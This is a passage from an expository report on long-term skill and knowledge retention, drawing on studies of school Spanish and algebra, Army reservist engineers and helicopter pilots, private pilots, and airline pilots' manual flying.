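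Bahrick tested different people at each retention interval, which is called a cross-sectional design. To estimate forgetting between year 5 and year 25, he compared people who had finished their Spanish 5 years before with others who had finished 25 years before. He used multiple regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to allow for differences in how much Spanish they had originally learned. The design gives results in a few years instead of 50, and nobody gets extra practice from earlier tests. In an interview with West (1991), *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge*, Bahrick argued that no experimenter can control what people do over several decades, so researchers must either use non-experimental methods or not do the study at all.

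Knowledge of school Spanish declined steeply for the first three to six years, stayed level for up to 30 years, and then declined again. That level depended on how much Spanish people had studied and on their grades. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991) note in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education* that people with high grades and more courses still scored 80% on some of the tests after 50 years.

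Unlike any of the three curves fitted to Tatel's figures, Bahrick's curve drops to a floor and stops there for decades. If p is the share of knowledge that lasts, and k is the rate at which the rest fades, then after t years

share kept = p + (1 − p) × e^(−kt)

If 40% of what a hypothetical student knew was durable and the rest halved every year, the student would keep 70% after one year, about 48% after three, 41% after six and 40% after 30. Over the first year or so, the student's scores would look much like those of someone who was going to forget everything.

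Bahrick concluded that knowledge lasts either no more than six years or more than 25, by his estimate. He called the durable state "permastore" and thought that knowledge enters it during training, if the training goes on long enough. Because he tested each person only once, he had to infer these life spans from group results and could not observe when anyone forgot a particular word.

Conway and colleagues describe an objection by the psychologist Ulric Neisser that people who seem to remember specific details may be reconstructing them from a general outline of the subject. Someone who has forgotten a Spanish verb form, for example, might rebuild it from a rule. This distinction matters less for a person returning to work than for theories of memory, as long as the reconstructed answer is right and comes quickly enough. But if Neisser is right, knowledge with no underlying pattern should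 fade faster.

Conway and colleagues tested this prediction on 373 people who had taken the same one-year course in cognitive psychology at Britain's Open University between three months and about ten years before. Memory for researchers' names fell faster than memory for concepts, but both leveled off above chance after about three years. Memory for general facts and research methods was already imperfect at three months but did not decline after that. Similar people who had never taken the course scored no better than chance, so general knowledge and clever guessing cannot explain the plateau, though former students could have reconstructed answers from an outline they learned on the course.

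The study also helps with a weakness in Bahrick's, where people who had gone longer without Spanish were also older. Bahrick's final decline, after 30 years or more, may be due more to aging than to disuse. Open University students start at very different ages, so Conway and colleagues could better separate aging from disuse, although their longest-lapsed group was still about 19 years older on average than their most recent one. About half of their participants had volunteered after personal contact or an advertisement. People who remember a subject well may be more willing to take a test on it, which would raise the scores.

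At the longer intervals, former students often answered correctly without realizing that they remembered the material. Returning staff may therefore overestimate how much they have forgotten, so employers should test them rather than ask.

### Algebra, and the effect of studying for longer

Bahrick and Lynda Hall used a similar method for mathematics. According to West, they gave multiple-choice questions on algebra and plane geometry to 1,726 people and compared the results with questionnaires and student records. Econlib (2012) gives their ages as 19 to 84 and shows estimates of how algebra scores fell over a lifetime, grouped by the highest mathematics course people had taken. Those who had gone beyond calculus did best.

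The mathematics study, *Lifetime Maintenance of High School Mathematics Content*, thus supports the Spanish results on the importance of long study. *Here Come Facts for You to Forget* (2026), a commentary on research into what students remember, summarizes the study's finding that people who study more mathematics in college forget much less school algebra than people who stop at algebra. A calculus student constantly rearranges equations, so the later course provides years of practice at algebra.

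How quickly people forget seems to depend less on their ability than on how they studied. Bahrick told West that more able people did not forget more slowly, but he thought the way people had studied did change the rate. Good students still remember more years later because they start from a higher level, which AFT's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* illustrates with an A student and a C student of Spanish.

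He thought schools could make knowledge last much longer just by holding classes less often and spreading them over more years. As evidence, he pointed out that people retained material taught in both pre-algebra and algebra better than material taught only in pre-algebra. This is suggestive, but material taught in two courses gets more hours of practice as well as more widely spaced practice, and the comparison can't separate their effects. People who choose calculus may also differ from people who stop at algebra in ways that grades don't capture, such as how much they enjoy mathematics or whether they go into jobs that use it.

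Incidental use is a problem for all these studies. Bahrick's questionnaire partly deals with it for Spanish. He found no effect of practice on people's scores, but most had used the language too little for him to measure one. Incidental use is harder to rule out with algebra, because people meet it when they compare loans or help children with homework. According to AFT's article, researchers in the studies showing rapid forgetting had taken reasonable care that people were not going back over the material.

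The type of test also affects scores. On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who has forgotten everything still has a 25% chance of being right. A person who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55%. Partial memories help too, since a person may recognize an answer they couldn't produce. *Here Come Facts for You to Forget* reports that people do considerably worse when they have to recall the answer.

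A 1975 study by Bahrick and colleagues shows how large the gap between recognition and recall can become. They asked 392 high school graduates about their classmates, up to about 47 years after graduation. People could recognize names and faces and match them with about 90% accuracy for the first 15 years, and their recognition of faces held up for about 35 years. Their ability to recall names without help declined steadily throughout, which a test of recognition alone would have missed. Most work needs some of both. A bookkeeper may recognize a wrong entry on sight but has to recall the procedure for correcting it.

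### Why arbitrary sequences fade

The meta-analyses disagree about whether people retain continuous movements better than procedures, which are fixed sequences of steps. Gardlin and Sitterley report that procedures take much longer to relearn after the same time without practice. They attribute this largely to how the tasks are organized, and they reject the idea that the two kinds of task are fundamentally different. A moving target usually follows a pattern, while many early experiments on procedures had people press switches in a random order.

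Experiments that varied how a single task was organized give this explanation some support. In a tracking experiment by Swink and colleagues (1967), people retained more when they could predict where the target would go. Naylor and colleagues (1962) found that people with less training remembered a procedure better when it had a regular order. A later experiment by the same group gave mixed results, and in another tracking study the people with the most predictable task had the best scores when they returned but had also lost the most. So organization clearly helps people reach a high level, but whether it slows the loss is less certain.

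Feedback probably matters as well. Someone steering a vehicle can see at once that it is drifting left and correct it, and makes many such corrections every minute, so each minute of relearning contains a lot of practice. Someone who has forgotten the seventh switch in a sequence may get no hint from the equipment, and has to finish the whole procedure before trying that step again. Frequent feedback could explain why Fleishman and Parker's trainees recovered in a few minutes. Hammerton's joystick task also provided feedback, but his colleagues still lost most of their skill in six months. Because the joystick controlled acceleration, they had to act well before they could see the result, which made the feedback harder to use.

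Names and isolated facts, like the items in a random sequence, are hard to work out from one another. Knowing a psychologist's theory doesn't help anyone work out the psychologist's surname, but one concept in a course often leads to another, so a person who has learned a connected subject has several ways to recall a forgotten point. Long, spaced study gives people more chances to build those connections, and Bahrick believed that repeated sessions over an extended period move knowledge into permastore. The evidence for spacing is weaker for movement, since Fleishman and Parker found that its advantage in retraining disappeared within a week.

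People can at least write down arbitrary steps. Grimsley (1969) trained soldiers on a 92-step procedure for a missile control panel, and after four weeks their performance had dropped by an average of 16%. In a second experiment, he gave returning soldiers 15 minutes to prepare. Those who studied written instructions and a full-size drawing of the panel did better than those who had only the instructions, and needed less time to retrain. A person returning to a job after years away might recover the order of the steps from a checklist and a picture of the equipment, leaving most of the training time for judgment and movement, which they can't get from a checklist.

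## Army reservists recalled after years away: combat engineers and helicopter pilots

Most people who leave a job never go back to it, so researchers rarely get to test large groups on work they gave up years ago. But the US Army can order former soldiers back to their old jobs, and during recalls in the 1980s and 1990s its researchers measured how much skill the soldiers still had, how much retraining they needed and who relearned fastest.

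### Why the Army depends on lapsed skills

The Individual Ready Reserve is a pool of former soldiers, most of whom have finished active service but still have years left on their military obligation. Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues (1986) examined it for the research organization RAND in *Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options*. From 1984, the obligation for new soldiers was eight years instead of six, so someone who served three years on active duty could spend the next five as a civilian subject to recall. Members of the pool belong to no unit, and in the mid-1980s fewer than 5% of the enlisted members received any refresher training. In a major war, the Army planned to use them to fill gaps in its units and later to replace casualties.

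These reservists resemble lapsed experts more closely than the students in most experiments do. They had all qualified for the job, and many had done it for years. The Army knew when they had left, and when they returned it trained them to the standards required of serving soldiers. Bodilly and colleagues found little earlier research to help the Army predict how such people would perform, and recommended testing soldiers as they left active duty to provide a baseline.

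Civilian work can help maintain a military skill. In a Navy survey of individual reservists from 16 occupations, those with related civilian jobs reported much less skill deterioration. An Army medic who joins an ambulance service keeps practicing, but few civilian jobs involve laying mines or assembling military bridges. Combat engineers do both, so they provide a fairly clean test of how disuse affects skills.

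### The 1991 call-up

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the Army called up about 20,000 members of the Individual Ready Reserve. It chose people who had entered the reserve within the previous 12 months, expecting them to need the least retraining. Evans (1992), in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*, followed one company of 241 infantrymen through refresher training at Fort Benning, Georgia. Most did well, except on a fitness test taken in poor conditions, and had apparently lost little of their basic skills. Soldiers who had come straight from an active unit did better than the rest. Time in the reserve made little difference, but nobody had been there for long.

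Evans also summarizes a wider analysis of the call-up, published in 1991 by Robert Wisher and colleagues at the Army Research Institute, that used test scores for 6,390 soldiers. Job knowledge declined mostly within the first six months, while shooting skills declined mostly after ten months. Soldiers' scores on an earlier test of job skills best predicted how well they had kept their skills. General aptitude also predicted written test scores, but not shooting scores.

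Soldiers' ratings of their own skill agreed well with their test results, but most of them rated themselves just before leaving the training site, when the refresher course had already shown them what they could do. This may explain why they judged themselves more accurately than the former psychology students described earlier, who often knew more than they realized.

### Five days of retraining for combat engineers

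The 1991 call-up covered absences of up to a year. The best evidence on longer absences comes from a 1993 exercise at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) reports tests there of 99 combat engineers and 27 carpentry and masonry specialists who had left active duty between 7 months and more than 10 years earlier. All had volunteered for two weeks' paid training.

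The main analysis covers the 76 engineers who attended most of the training and had nearly complete records. Half had served at least one full tour of active duty, lasting between 21 and 160 months. The other half had entered through the National Guard or an Army Reserve unit and had spent only three to nine months on active duty, for their initial training.

Retraining lasted five days, from 4:30 in the morning to 10 at night each day. The soldiers spent the first two days on fitness, rifle practice and general soldiering. The engineers had 27 scheduled hours over the other three days for their own trade, including knots, bridge assembly, explosives and mines. Instructors demonstrated each task, let the soldiers practice it briefly, then tested them on it.

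The engineers also took a written test before and after the course, with different questions each time. Their average score rose from 62% to 74% on questions about the engineering tasks in the course, but stayed at 48% on questions about other tasks. Refreshing part of the job evidently did not bring back knowledge of the rest, so retraining time will depend on how many tasks a returning worker has to perform.

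Wisher and colleagues counted engineers as proficient if they scored at least 70%. After the course, 75% of those with a full tour were proficient, compared with 53% of those with initial training only. The difference by aptitude was larger. Among engineers who scored above the 50th percentile on the military's entrance test, 93% were proficient. The published summary gives 47% for those below it, but the detailed results imply 17 out of 40, or 43%.

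| Service and aptitude | Engineers | Proficient before | Proficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 18 | 78% | 100% |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 18 | 44% | 50% |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 12 | 25% | 83% |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 22 | 9% | 36% |

Experience seems to have mattered mostly for how much the engineers still knew when they arrived, and aptitude for how much they relearned in a short course. Before the course, 61% of the engineers who had served a full tour were proficient, compared with 15% of those with initial training only. Five days of retraining cut this lead from 46 percentage points to 22, but the lead of the higher-aptitude engineers grew from 32 points to 51.

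The full-tour group also had higher aptitude scores, so the benefit of experience is somewhat smaller than the difference between the headline figures. If half of each group had scored above the 50th percentile in aptitude, the results would have been 75% and about 60%.

Serving engineers with higher aptitude also did better on this test, so the reservists, like Bahrick's mathematics students, had probably started from different levels, and those with higher aptitude did not necessarily forget more slowly. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because the groups were small. One had only 12 people, so a single extra pass would raise its pass rate by eight percentage points.

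### Whether the number of years mattered

The Army recalled the most recent leavers first. Wisher and colleagues questioned this because time away appeared to have no systematic effect. They compared engineers who had been away for up to two years, two to four years, and longer. The three groups did not differ significantly in written scores before or after the course, or in hands-on performance. The researchers advised the Army to consider first whether someone had served a full tour, then aptitude, and only then time away.

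The sample was too small to support this conclusion. The researchers split the 31 engineers with only initial training by aptitude and by three lengths of absence. That left about five people in each group, enough to detect only a very large effect. For the full-tour engineers, the effect of time away on written scores narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.06). When the researchers counted time away in months instead of sorting people into three bands, it did significantly predict scores after the course. They mention this regression, which covered 67 engineers, but their conclusions do not reflect it.

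The hands-on results also leave room for an effect. Among engineers with initial training only, those who had been away longest completed fewer tasks without error or help:

| Tasks completed without error or help | Up to 24 months away | 25 to 48 months | Over 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 98% | 90% | 87% |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 81% | 83% | 68% |
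| Full tour, higher aptitude | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 83% | 89% | 77% |

The declines of 11 and 13 points in the first two rows are not statistically significant, but losses of that size would matter to anyone working with explosives. The full-tour engineers show no consistent trend, perhaps because years of practice had protected their skills.

The carpenters and masons are too few for firm conclusions. Eleven who had been away for four years or less raised their average score from 60% to 68%, and eight who had been away longer went from 51% to 59%. Both groups gained about eight points, so the second group stayed nine points behind, as would be expected if longer absence lowers the starting point without affecting the ability to relearn. However, that gap could easily be due to chance, because the groups were so small and the carpenters' average on basic carpentry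 questions outside the course fell by six points between the two tests.

Time since active duty is also an imperfect measure of disuse. Many of the engineers who had only initial training later served in part-time units, and the researchers could not find out how much engineering they did there. Someone who finished training six years earlier might have practiced until a year before the exercise.

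The volunteers probably differed from other former soldiers too. Nearly a quarter had been away for more than eight years, longer than the military obligation lasts, so they must have chosen to extend their reserve service. People with less interest had more chances to drop out as the years passed. Comparing the remaining long-absent volunteers with recent leavers would therefore understate the effect of time away.

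Even so, additional years away may really have only a modest effect. In 1991, most of the loss in job knowledge appeared within six months, and everyone in the 1993 exercise had been away for at least seven months. If the engineers had already lost most of what they would lose, the difference between two years away and six would be hard to detect. In Bahrick's study, retention of Spanish learned in school also leveled off, but only after several years.

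### Passing a test straight after the lesson

The engineers did well on the hands-on tests, which they took immediately after the instructor's demonstration and a short practice. Those with a full tour completed 85% of tasks without error or help, and those with only initial training completed 81%. When instructors corrected mistakes during the test, the final pass rates rose to 97% and 94%.

These figures show what people could do minutes after a lesson. A test before the lesson would have been the most informative. The instructors invited soldiers to try each task without retraining, but very few volunteered, and those who did generally failed. Many engineers must have been unable to do at least some of their old tasks on arrival, but no one measured how many tasks they could no longer do.

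No one retested the engineers some weeks later. Wisher and colleagues warn that soldiers may have copied what they had just seen and could fail the same task later without help. The written results support this concern, since engineers who needed the most prompting in the hands-on tests also tended to score worst on the written test at the end of the course. Lower-aptitude engineers who had only initial training needed an average of 2.7 prompts on each test where they needed help, compared with 1.0 for their higher-aptitude colleagues. Nearly all the engineers passed after five days, but some probably did not gain a lasting skill.

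### Helicopter pilots after nine years

The Army began retraining former helicopter pilots in 1978. Planners estimated that a major war would require 1.3 to 1.8 pilots for every cockpit seat, and the Army had only one. Former pilots could fill the gap if they relearned to fly quickly enough. Few could leave their civilian jobs for more than about 19 days a year, so the Army designed a course of that length.

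In 1982, 47 former pilots took the course at Fort Rucker, Alabama. They had logged a median of 1,622 flight hours and had left active service 1 to 19 years earlier. On an initial check ride, a test flight with an examiner, they performed only 14% of the tasks to the Army's standard. The engineers' exercise did not include a first-attempt measurement like this. After an average of 17 hours of flight training and about 20 hours of supervised study, they had all relearned the basic tasks.

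The longer these pilots had been out of the service, the more flight hours and days of study they needed. Pilots with more military flying experience needed fewer flight hours but spent just as long studying. Experience apparently helped them retain their aircraft handling skills but not their knowledge of regulations and procedures.

The following year, 24 of the 47 pilots returned for a second course after a year without practice. Ruffner, Wick and Bickley described their results in *Retention of Helicopter Flight Skills* (1984). When these 24 first came back, they had not flown on active duty for a median of 9.3 years, and they needed an average of 16.2 flight hours to regain proficiency on 37 tasks. After the additional year without practice, they needed an average of 13.8 hours.

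The pilots needed 16.2 hours of flying to retrain after 9.3 years away and 13.8 hours after one year. The first gap was about nine times as long, but retraining took only 17% more flying. If the need for retraining grew steadily with time, one year away would have required less than two hours, so most of the loss must have come early. The paper's subtitle raises the possibility of a "critical period" for losing proficiency, and these results suggest one within the first year.

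That conclusion depends on treating the pilots' year after the refresher course as equivalent to their first year out of the Army. They left active service with hundreds or thousands of flying hours, many of them recent. In the refresher course a year before the second test, they relearned the same tasks in about 16 hours after a long break. Skills rebuilt this quickly may fade faster than skills used every week, because people have had little chance to overlearn them again. If so, pilots would lose less in their first year after active service than these results imply.

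Practice effects bias the result in the opposite direction. By the second year, the pilots knew the course, the study guide and the check ride, and had recently flown every task, which should have shortened their retraining. A pilot with equally fragile skills who had never taken the course might have needed more than 13.8 hours after a year away. The two biases may partly cancel out, but it is unclear from the experiment which is larger.

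Ruffner led an experiment with another group, 79 Army pilots in staff jobs who flew only to keep up their qualifications. He barred some of them from flying for six months and assigned the others different amounts of practice on 47 basic tasks. Even the pilots who did not fly showed no significant decline. Their confidence did not reliably predict how well they flew.

Active pilots kept their basic skills for six months, while the recalled pilots were below standard on more than half of their tasks after a year. Either much of the decline happens between six and twelve months, or recently retrained pilots forget faster than those who have flown continuously. Testing pilots at several points during their first two years away would distinguish between these explanations. Ruffner's experiment did not test instrument flying or most emergency procedures, and these skills could fade sooner.

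Flight hours may also understate the difference between one year away and nine. On their initial check rides, the returning pilots performed 45% of tasks to standard in the second year, compared with 14% for the whole group in the first. They had kept far more skill after the shorter gap, yet needed only two or three fewer hours of training. Even a pilot who remembers a lot has to fly some hours, because the instructor has to see each maneuver. A straight line through the two results (17 hours with 86% of tasks below standard, 14 hours with 55%) implies that even a pilot who had forgotten nothing would need nearly nine hours. Two points are too few to establish this figure, but a fixed minimum of several hours is plausible, and it would make flight hours a poor measure of how fast the skill declined.

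### What retraining saved

According to the U.S. Army Aviation Center's *Evaluation of the 175/40 Initial Entry Rotary Wing Flight Training Program* (1979), students in the Army's basic helicopter course from 1977 spent 175 hours in the air and 40 in a simulator, compared with 180 and 20 in the previous version. Most of the recalled pilots had left the service years before 1977, so they had trained under the earlier version or one of its predecessors.

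With the 180-hour course as the original learning time, the savings are

(180 − 16.2) / 180 = 91%

This overstates the savings, because the full course also taught instrument flying and combat tactics, which go well beyond the 37 basic tasks. Compared with the 85 flight hours of the first phase alone, the savings are 81%. That figure is probably too low, because students were still learning basic tasks in the next phase, when they moved to a larger helicopter.

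| Original training used for comparison | Flight hours | Savings after a median of 9.3 years | Savings after one further year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full course before 1977 | 180 | 91% | 92% |
| First phase only | 85 | 81% | 84% |

The savings for basic flying are therefore between 81% and 91% after nine years away, and only slightly higher after one year. Half of the original 47 pilots also completed tactical training within their first 19 days, which took an average of 4.3 more flight hours.

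The flying needed to retrain a pilot costs 9% as much as the flying in the full original course, assuming an hour in the air costs the same in both. At an illustrative $1,000 an hour, the Army would spend $16,200 on flying for each returning pilot and $180,000 for each new one. Accommodation, pay and classroom time would add to both totals.

The same figures raise doubts about annual refresher courses. A pilot who took one in each of the nine years after leaving, at 13.8 hours a time, would have used about 124 flight hours, while a single course at the end of that period took about 16. Annual courses would have kept pilots readier in the meantime, but the pilots would still have needed retraining before flying, since even after one year they met the standard on fewer than half of their tasks. Bodilly and colleagues argue that periodic refreshers generally suit skills the Army needs immediately,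 while other skills can wait until a mobilization if there is time to retrain then. For basic helicopter flying, waiting would use far fewer flight hours, as long as the Army could spare 19 days for retraining.

### Predicting which tasks people will forget

Testing thousands of reservists on every task would be expensive, so in the 1980s the Army Research Institute developed a questionnaire called the User's Decision Aid. It predicts what share of a group of soldiers can still do a task after a given number of months without practice. Someone who knows the task well answers ten questions about it:

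1. Is there a checklist or other memory aid?
2. How good is that aid?
3. How many steps does the task have?
4. Must the steps follow a set order?
5. Do built-in cues show whether each step is correct?
6. Is there a time limit, and is it hard to meet?
7. How much thinking does the task require?
8. How many facts must the soldier memorize?
9. How hard are those facts to remember?
10. How much control of movement does the task demand?

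Each answer carries points, and a higher total means soldiers should retain the task better. The user adds up the points and looks up the total in a table, which gives the predicted percentage of soldiers who can still do the task after each month. A commander then decides what percentage is acceptable and schedules a refresher before the prediction falls below it.

One of the general tasks in the 1993 exercise, for example, was taking a bearing with a military compass. The soldier opens the compass, holds it level, lines up the sight with a landmark and reads the dial.

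| Feature | Likely answer | Effect on predicted retention |
|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | None | Lowers it |
| Number of steps | About four | Raises it slightly |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Lowers it slightly |
| Built-in cues | Yes for sighting, no for reading the dial | Raises it slightly |
| Time limit | None, or easy to meet | Raises it |
| Thinking required | Little | Raises it |
| Facts to memorize | Few, such as which scale shows degrees | Raises it |
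| Control of movement | A steady hand | Little effect |

Soldiers should retain this task fairly well. If the table predicted that 70% could still do it after six months, a commander recalling 100 soldiers at that point would expect about 30 to fail at the first attempt. If at least 80% had to be able to do it, the refresher would have to come before six months.

In the 1993 exercise, drill sergeants rated how much training each general task required, from 0 for none to 3 for full training. The compass task averaged 1.6, near the middle of the 12 tasks. Putting on and storing a gas mask needed the least training, at 0.5, and using a Claymore mine needed the most, at 2.5. The compass rating is compatible with a fairly favorable prediction, but it does not really test the method because the sergeants rated training effort, not retention.

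The Decision Aid's question about steps seems to conflict with Tatel's finding that people lost skill more slowly on tasks with many steps, but the two may measure different things. The Decision Aid predicts whether a soldier can complete the whole task, and forgetting one step is enough to fail. A soldier with an independent 95% chance of remembering each step has a 77% chance of completing a 5-step task and a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task. Tatel pooled changes in average scores, and someone who remembers 19 of 20 steps still scores well.

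A larger weakness is that the Decision Aid's questions concern only the task. The 1993 engineers all took a test on the same material, but before retraining the proportion who were proficient ranged from 9% in one group to 78% in another. A single prediction would have been badly wrong for at least one group. The Decision Aid also covers absences of only up to about a year, and many reservists had been away for much longer. It could help a commander decide which tasks to retrain first, but deciding whom to recall and how long to retrain each person also requires information about their experience and aptitude.

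## Pilots who rarely fly by hand: private and airline pilots

The Army's recalled helicopter pilots had apparently lost most of their skill within a year of leaving, but nobody tested them during that year. In *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983) tested new private pilots just before they qualified and then three more times over two years. Every pilot therefore had a score from before the gap, which most studies of working skills lack.

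### Private pilots in their first two years

The pilots were 42 employees of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Most were engineers and technicians who had learned to fly for an earlier research project. Thirty-three returned for testing after 8 months, 26 after 16 months and 21 after 24 months. Each test took about three hours in a small single-engine airplane and covered 29 tasks. An examiner recorded whether airspeed, heading and other measures stayed within a set tolerance, such as five knots either side of the target speed.

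The pilots got 8.9% of these measures wrong when they qualified, 38.1% after 16 months and 42.4% after 24. By then they had become significantly worse at every task in the analysis except the engine check before takeoff, the only task with a checklist.

These averages don't show how early the loss came, because many of the pilots took further courses. Before the 8-month test, some had about 40 hours of instrument training, in which they learned to fly without looking outside. Others took most of theirs between the 8-month and 16-month tests, and a small group had no further training.

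| Rise in error rate, in percentage points (pilots) | First 8 months | 8 to 16 months | 16 to 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early instrument training | 5.8 (11) | 21.5 (8) | 4.5 (6) |
| Later instrument training | 20.3 (15) | 8.9 (12) | 1.3 (11) |
| No further training | 26.6 (7) | −1.5 (4) | too few to compare |

The pilots who received no further training almost completely stopped flying, and nearly all their loss of skill came in the first eight months. Early training delayed the loss but did not prevent it. In the eight months after their course ended, the error rate of the pilots trained early rose by about as much as that of the pilots trained later had risen at the start.

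At eight months, the early group also made fewer errors than the later group on all nine maneuvers that the instrument course had not included, and the difference was significant for six. Practicing some flying skills evidently helped to preserve others.

These pilots had only about 73 flight hours when they qualified, far fewer than the Army pilots had, so they had done little overlearning. Childs and colleagues add that most were not dedicated to flying and probably did not rehearse it in their heads. More experienced or enthusiastic pilots would probably lose less in eight months.

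### What the private pilots forgot

| Share of measures within tolerance | At qualification | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-turns across a road | 88% | 54% | 53% | 41% |
| Climbing on instruments alone | 84% | 56% | 62% | 38% |
| Flying at the lowest controllable speed | 83% | 62% | 37% | 39% |
| Landing at an airfield without a control tower | 94% | 68% | 55% | 51% |
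| Radio communication | 100% | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| Forced landing | 95% | 74% | 67% | 76% |
| Engine check with a checklist | 100% | 98% | 100% | 94% |

Frequency of use explains part of this pattern. Over the first 16 months, pilots had performed the tasks that declined most on about 30% of their flights, and those that declined least on about 70%. They had also rated the tasks that declined most as harder when they qualified. But frequency doesn't explain why pilots kept their skill at forced landings better than at ordinary landings, since they rarely have reason to make a forced landing.

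Childs and colleagues suspect that most of the loss was cognitive, meaning that pilots could still move the controls but forgot what to do next. On the 24-month test, every pilot misunderstood or failed to follow at least one instruction from air traffic control. When navigating by a radio beacon, 83% did not check that they had tuned to the right one. The evidence is indirect, because the score sheet recorded errors but not their causes. A pilot who leveled off at the wrong altitude might have forgotten the altitude, forgotten to stop climbing or handled the airplane badly, and the recorded error would be the same in each case.

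Before the eight-month test, the pilots predicted how well they would do. Their overall predictions correlated moderately with their results (0.50), and the ratings they gave just after the flight correlated more strongly (0.69). For individual tasks, the average correlation was only 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the differences between pilots. The study's abstract describes their ability to judge specific tasks as negligible. That slightly understates it, but many pilots could tell that their skills had faded but not which ones. Scores on a written exam fell from 91.5% to 82.2% in eight months but did not significantly predict errors in the air, so the exam could not replace a flight test.

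Poor self-assessment matters because private pilots largely decide for themselves when they need a refresher. US rules require a review with an instructor every two years, but Childs and colleagues criticized this requirement for not specifying which skills to check or what standard to apply. Two years is also a long wait if most of the skill loss comes in the first eight months.

Many private pilots fly very little. *Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* (2025) tracked 90 airplanes, each owned by one private pilot, and found that they flew a median of six hours in eight months. Of these, 24 did not fly at all. In a separate survey of 126 private pilots, 89% said they flew enough to stay proficient. The paper compared this flying with a requirement of 51 hours in eight months. That is how much the early-training group in the 1983 study happened to fly, much of it with an instructor,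 and nobody has shown that 40 hours would be too few.

### Airline pilots who fly with the computer on

Airline pilots fly regularly, but their skills fall into partial disuse because automation handles many of the tasks involved. An autopilot moves the controls, a flight director shows which control movements are needed, and a flight management computer follows the route. Another system detects equipment failures and displays suggested responses.

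*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well airline pilots fly when cockpit automation is off. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots went through about five hours of tests in a full simulator. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, 623 of them in the past year. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

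The pilots still flew well by hand. During arrivals, the researchers gave each pilot three courses, three speeds and three altitudes to hold, and counted a miss if the pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or if the course needle reached the end of its scale. With the autopilot and flight director off, the group missed 1 of 48 courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the automation on, they missed 0, 4 and 1, and the differences were not statistically significant.

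Pilots sometimes did worse when they mixed manual and automatic control than when they flew by hand. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speeds with the autopilot off but the automatic throttle and flight director on, compared with 2 of 32 when they handled everything themselves.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacon instead of using the flight management computer. They also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots to them.

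| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Recognizing the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterward | 6 of 16 |
| Holding altitude with one faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoiding a stall warning when all airspeed readings were false | 15 of 16 |

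Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without error. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to work out where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them. They almost always noticed the instrument faults, but many did not compare the faulty instrument with the working one across the cockpit. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

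The results fit a 1971 report by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner's team set out to follow up. After four months without flying, participants in the earlier experiment had kept their control skills well but had forgotten much of the procedures. The Army pilots' retraining is consistent with this, since experience reduced the flying time they needed but not the study.

The comparison is limited because nobody had tested the 747 pilots on these tasks earlier in their careers. Diagnosing a false airspeed reading without a warning message is hard, and some of them may never have been good at it. The handling and thinking tests also differed in difficulty, so a higher failure rate on one does not prove that the skill behind it faded faster.

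Lapses of attention may also account for some of the errors. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following what the computer is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. But a distracted pilot would also make more mistakes during the test even with no loss of skill, and one test session cannot separate these explanations.

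### Recent practice counts for more than experience

Hand-flying skills do show a decline when measured against a stricter standard. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation. Their performance on every maneuver fell below the level required for an airline pilot's certificate, although they believed their skills were still high. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, so the pilots they tested could have become noticeably less precise without failing.

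*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) measured how precisely 57 pilots from one European airline flew by hand. The airline assigned nearly all of them to the test as part of their normal duties, so few could have volunteered because they were confident in their skills. Late in a simulated flight the autopilot failed, and each pilot had to follow a radio guide beam down to the runway by hand.

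| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed beyond the licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had over four times the experience, yet they typically strayed more than twice as far from the guide beam. They were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so this comparison alone can't show that lack of practice was the cause.

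A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), dealt with part of that problem by separating the effect of route from the effect of rank, which goes with age and experience. It had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a similar approach by hand and compared four groups: short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers. The type of route was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total flight hours, hours on the same aircraft type or years since flight school.

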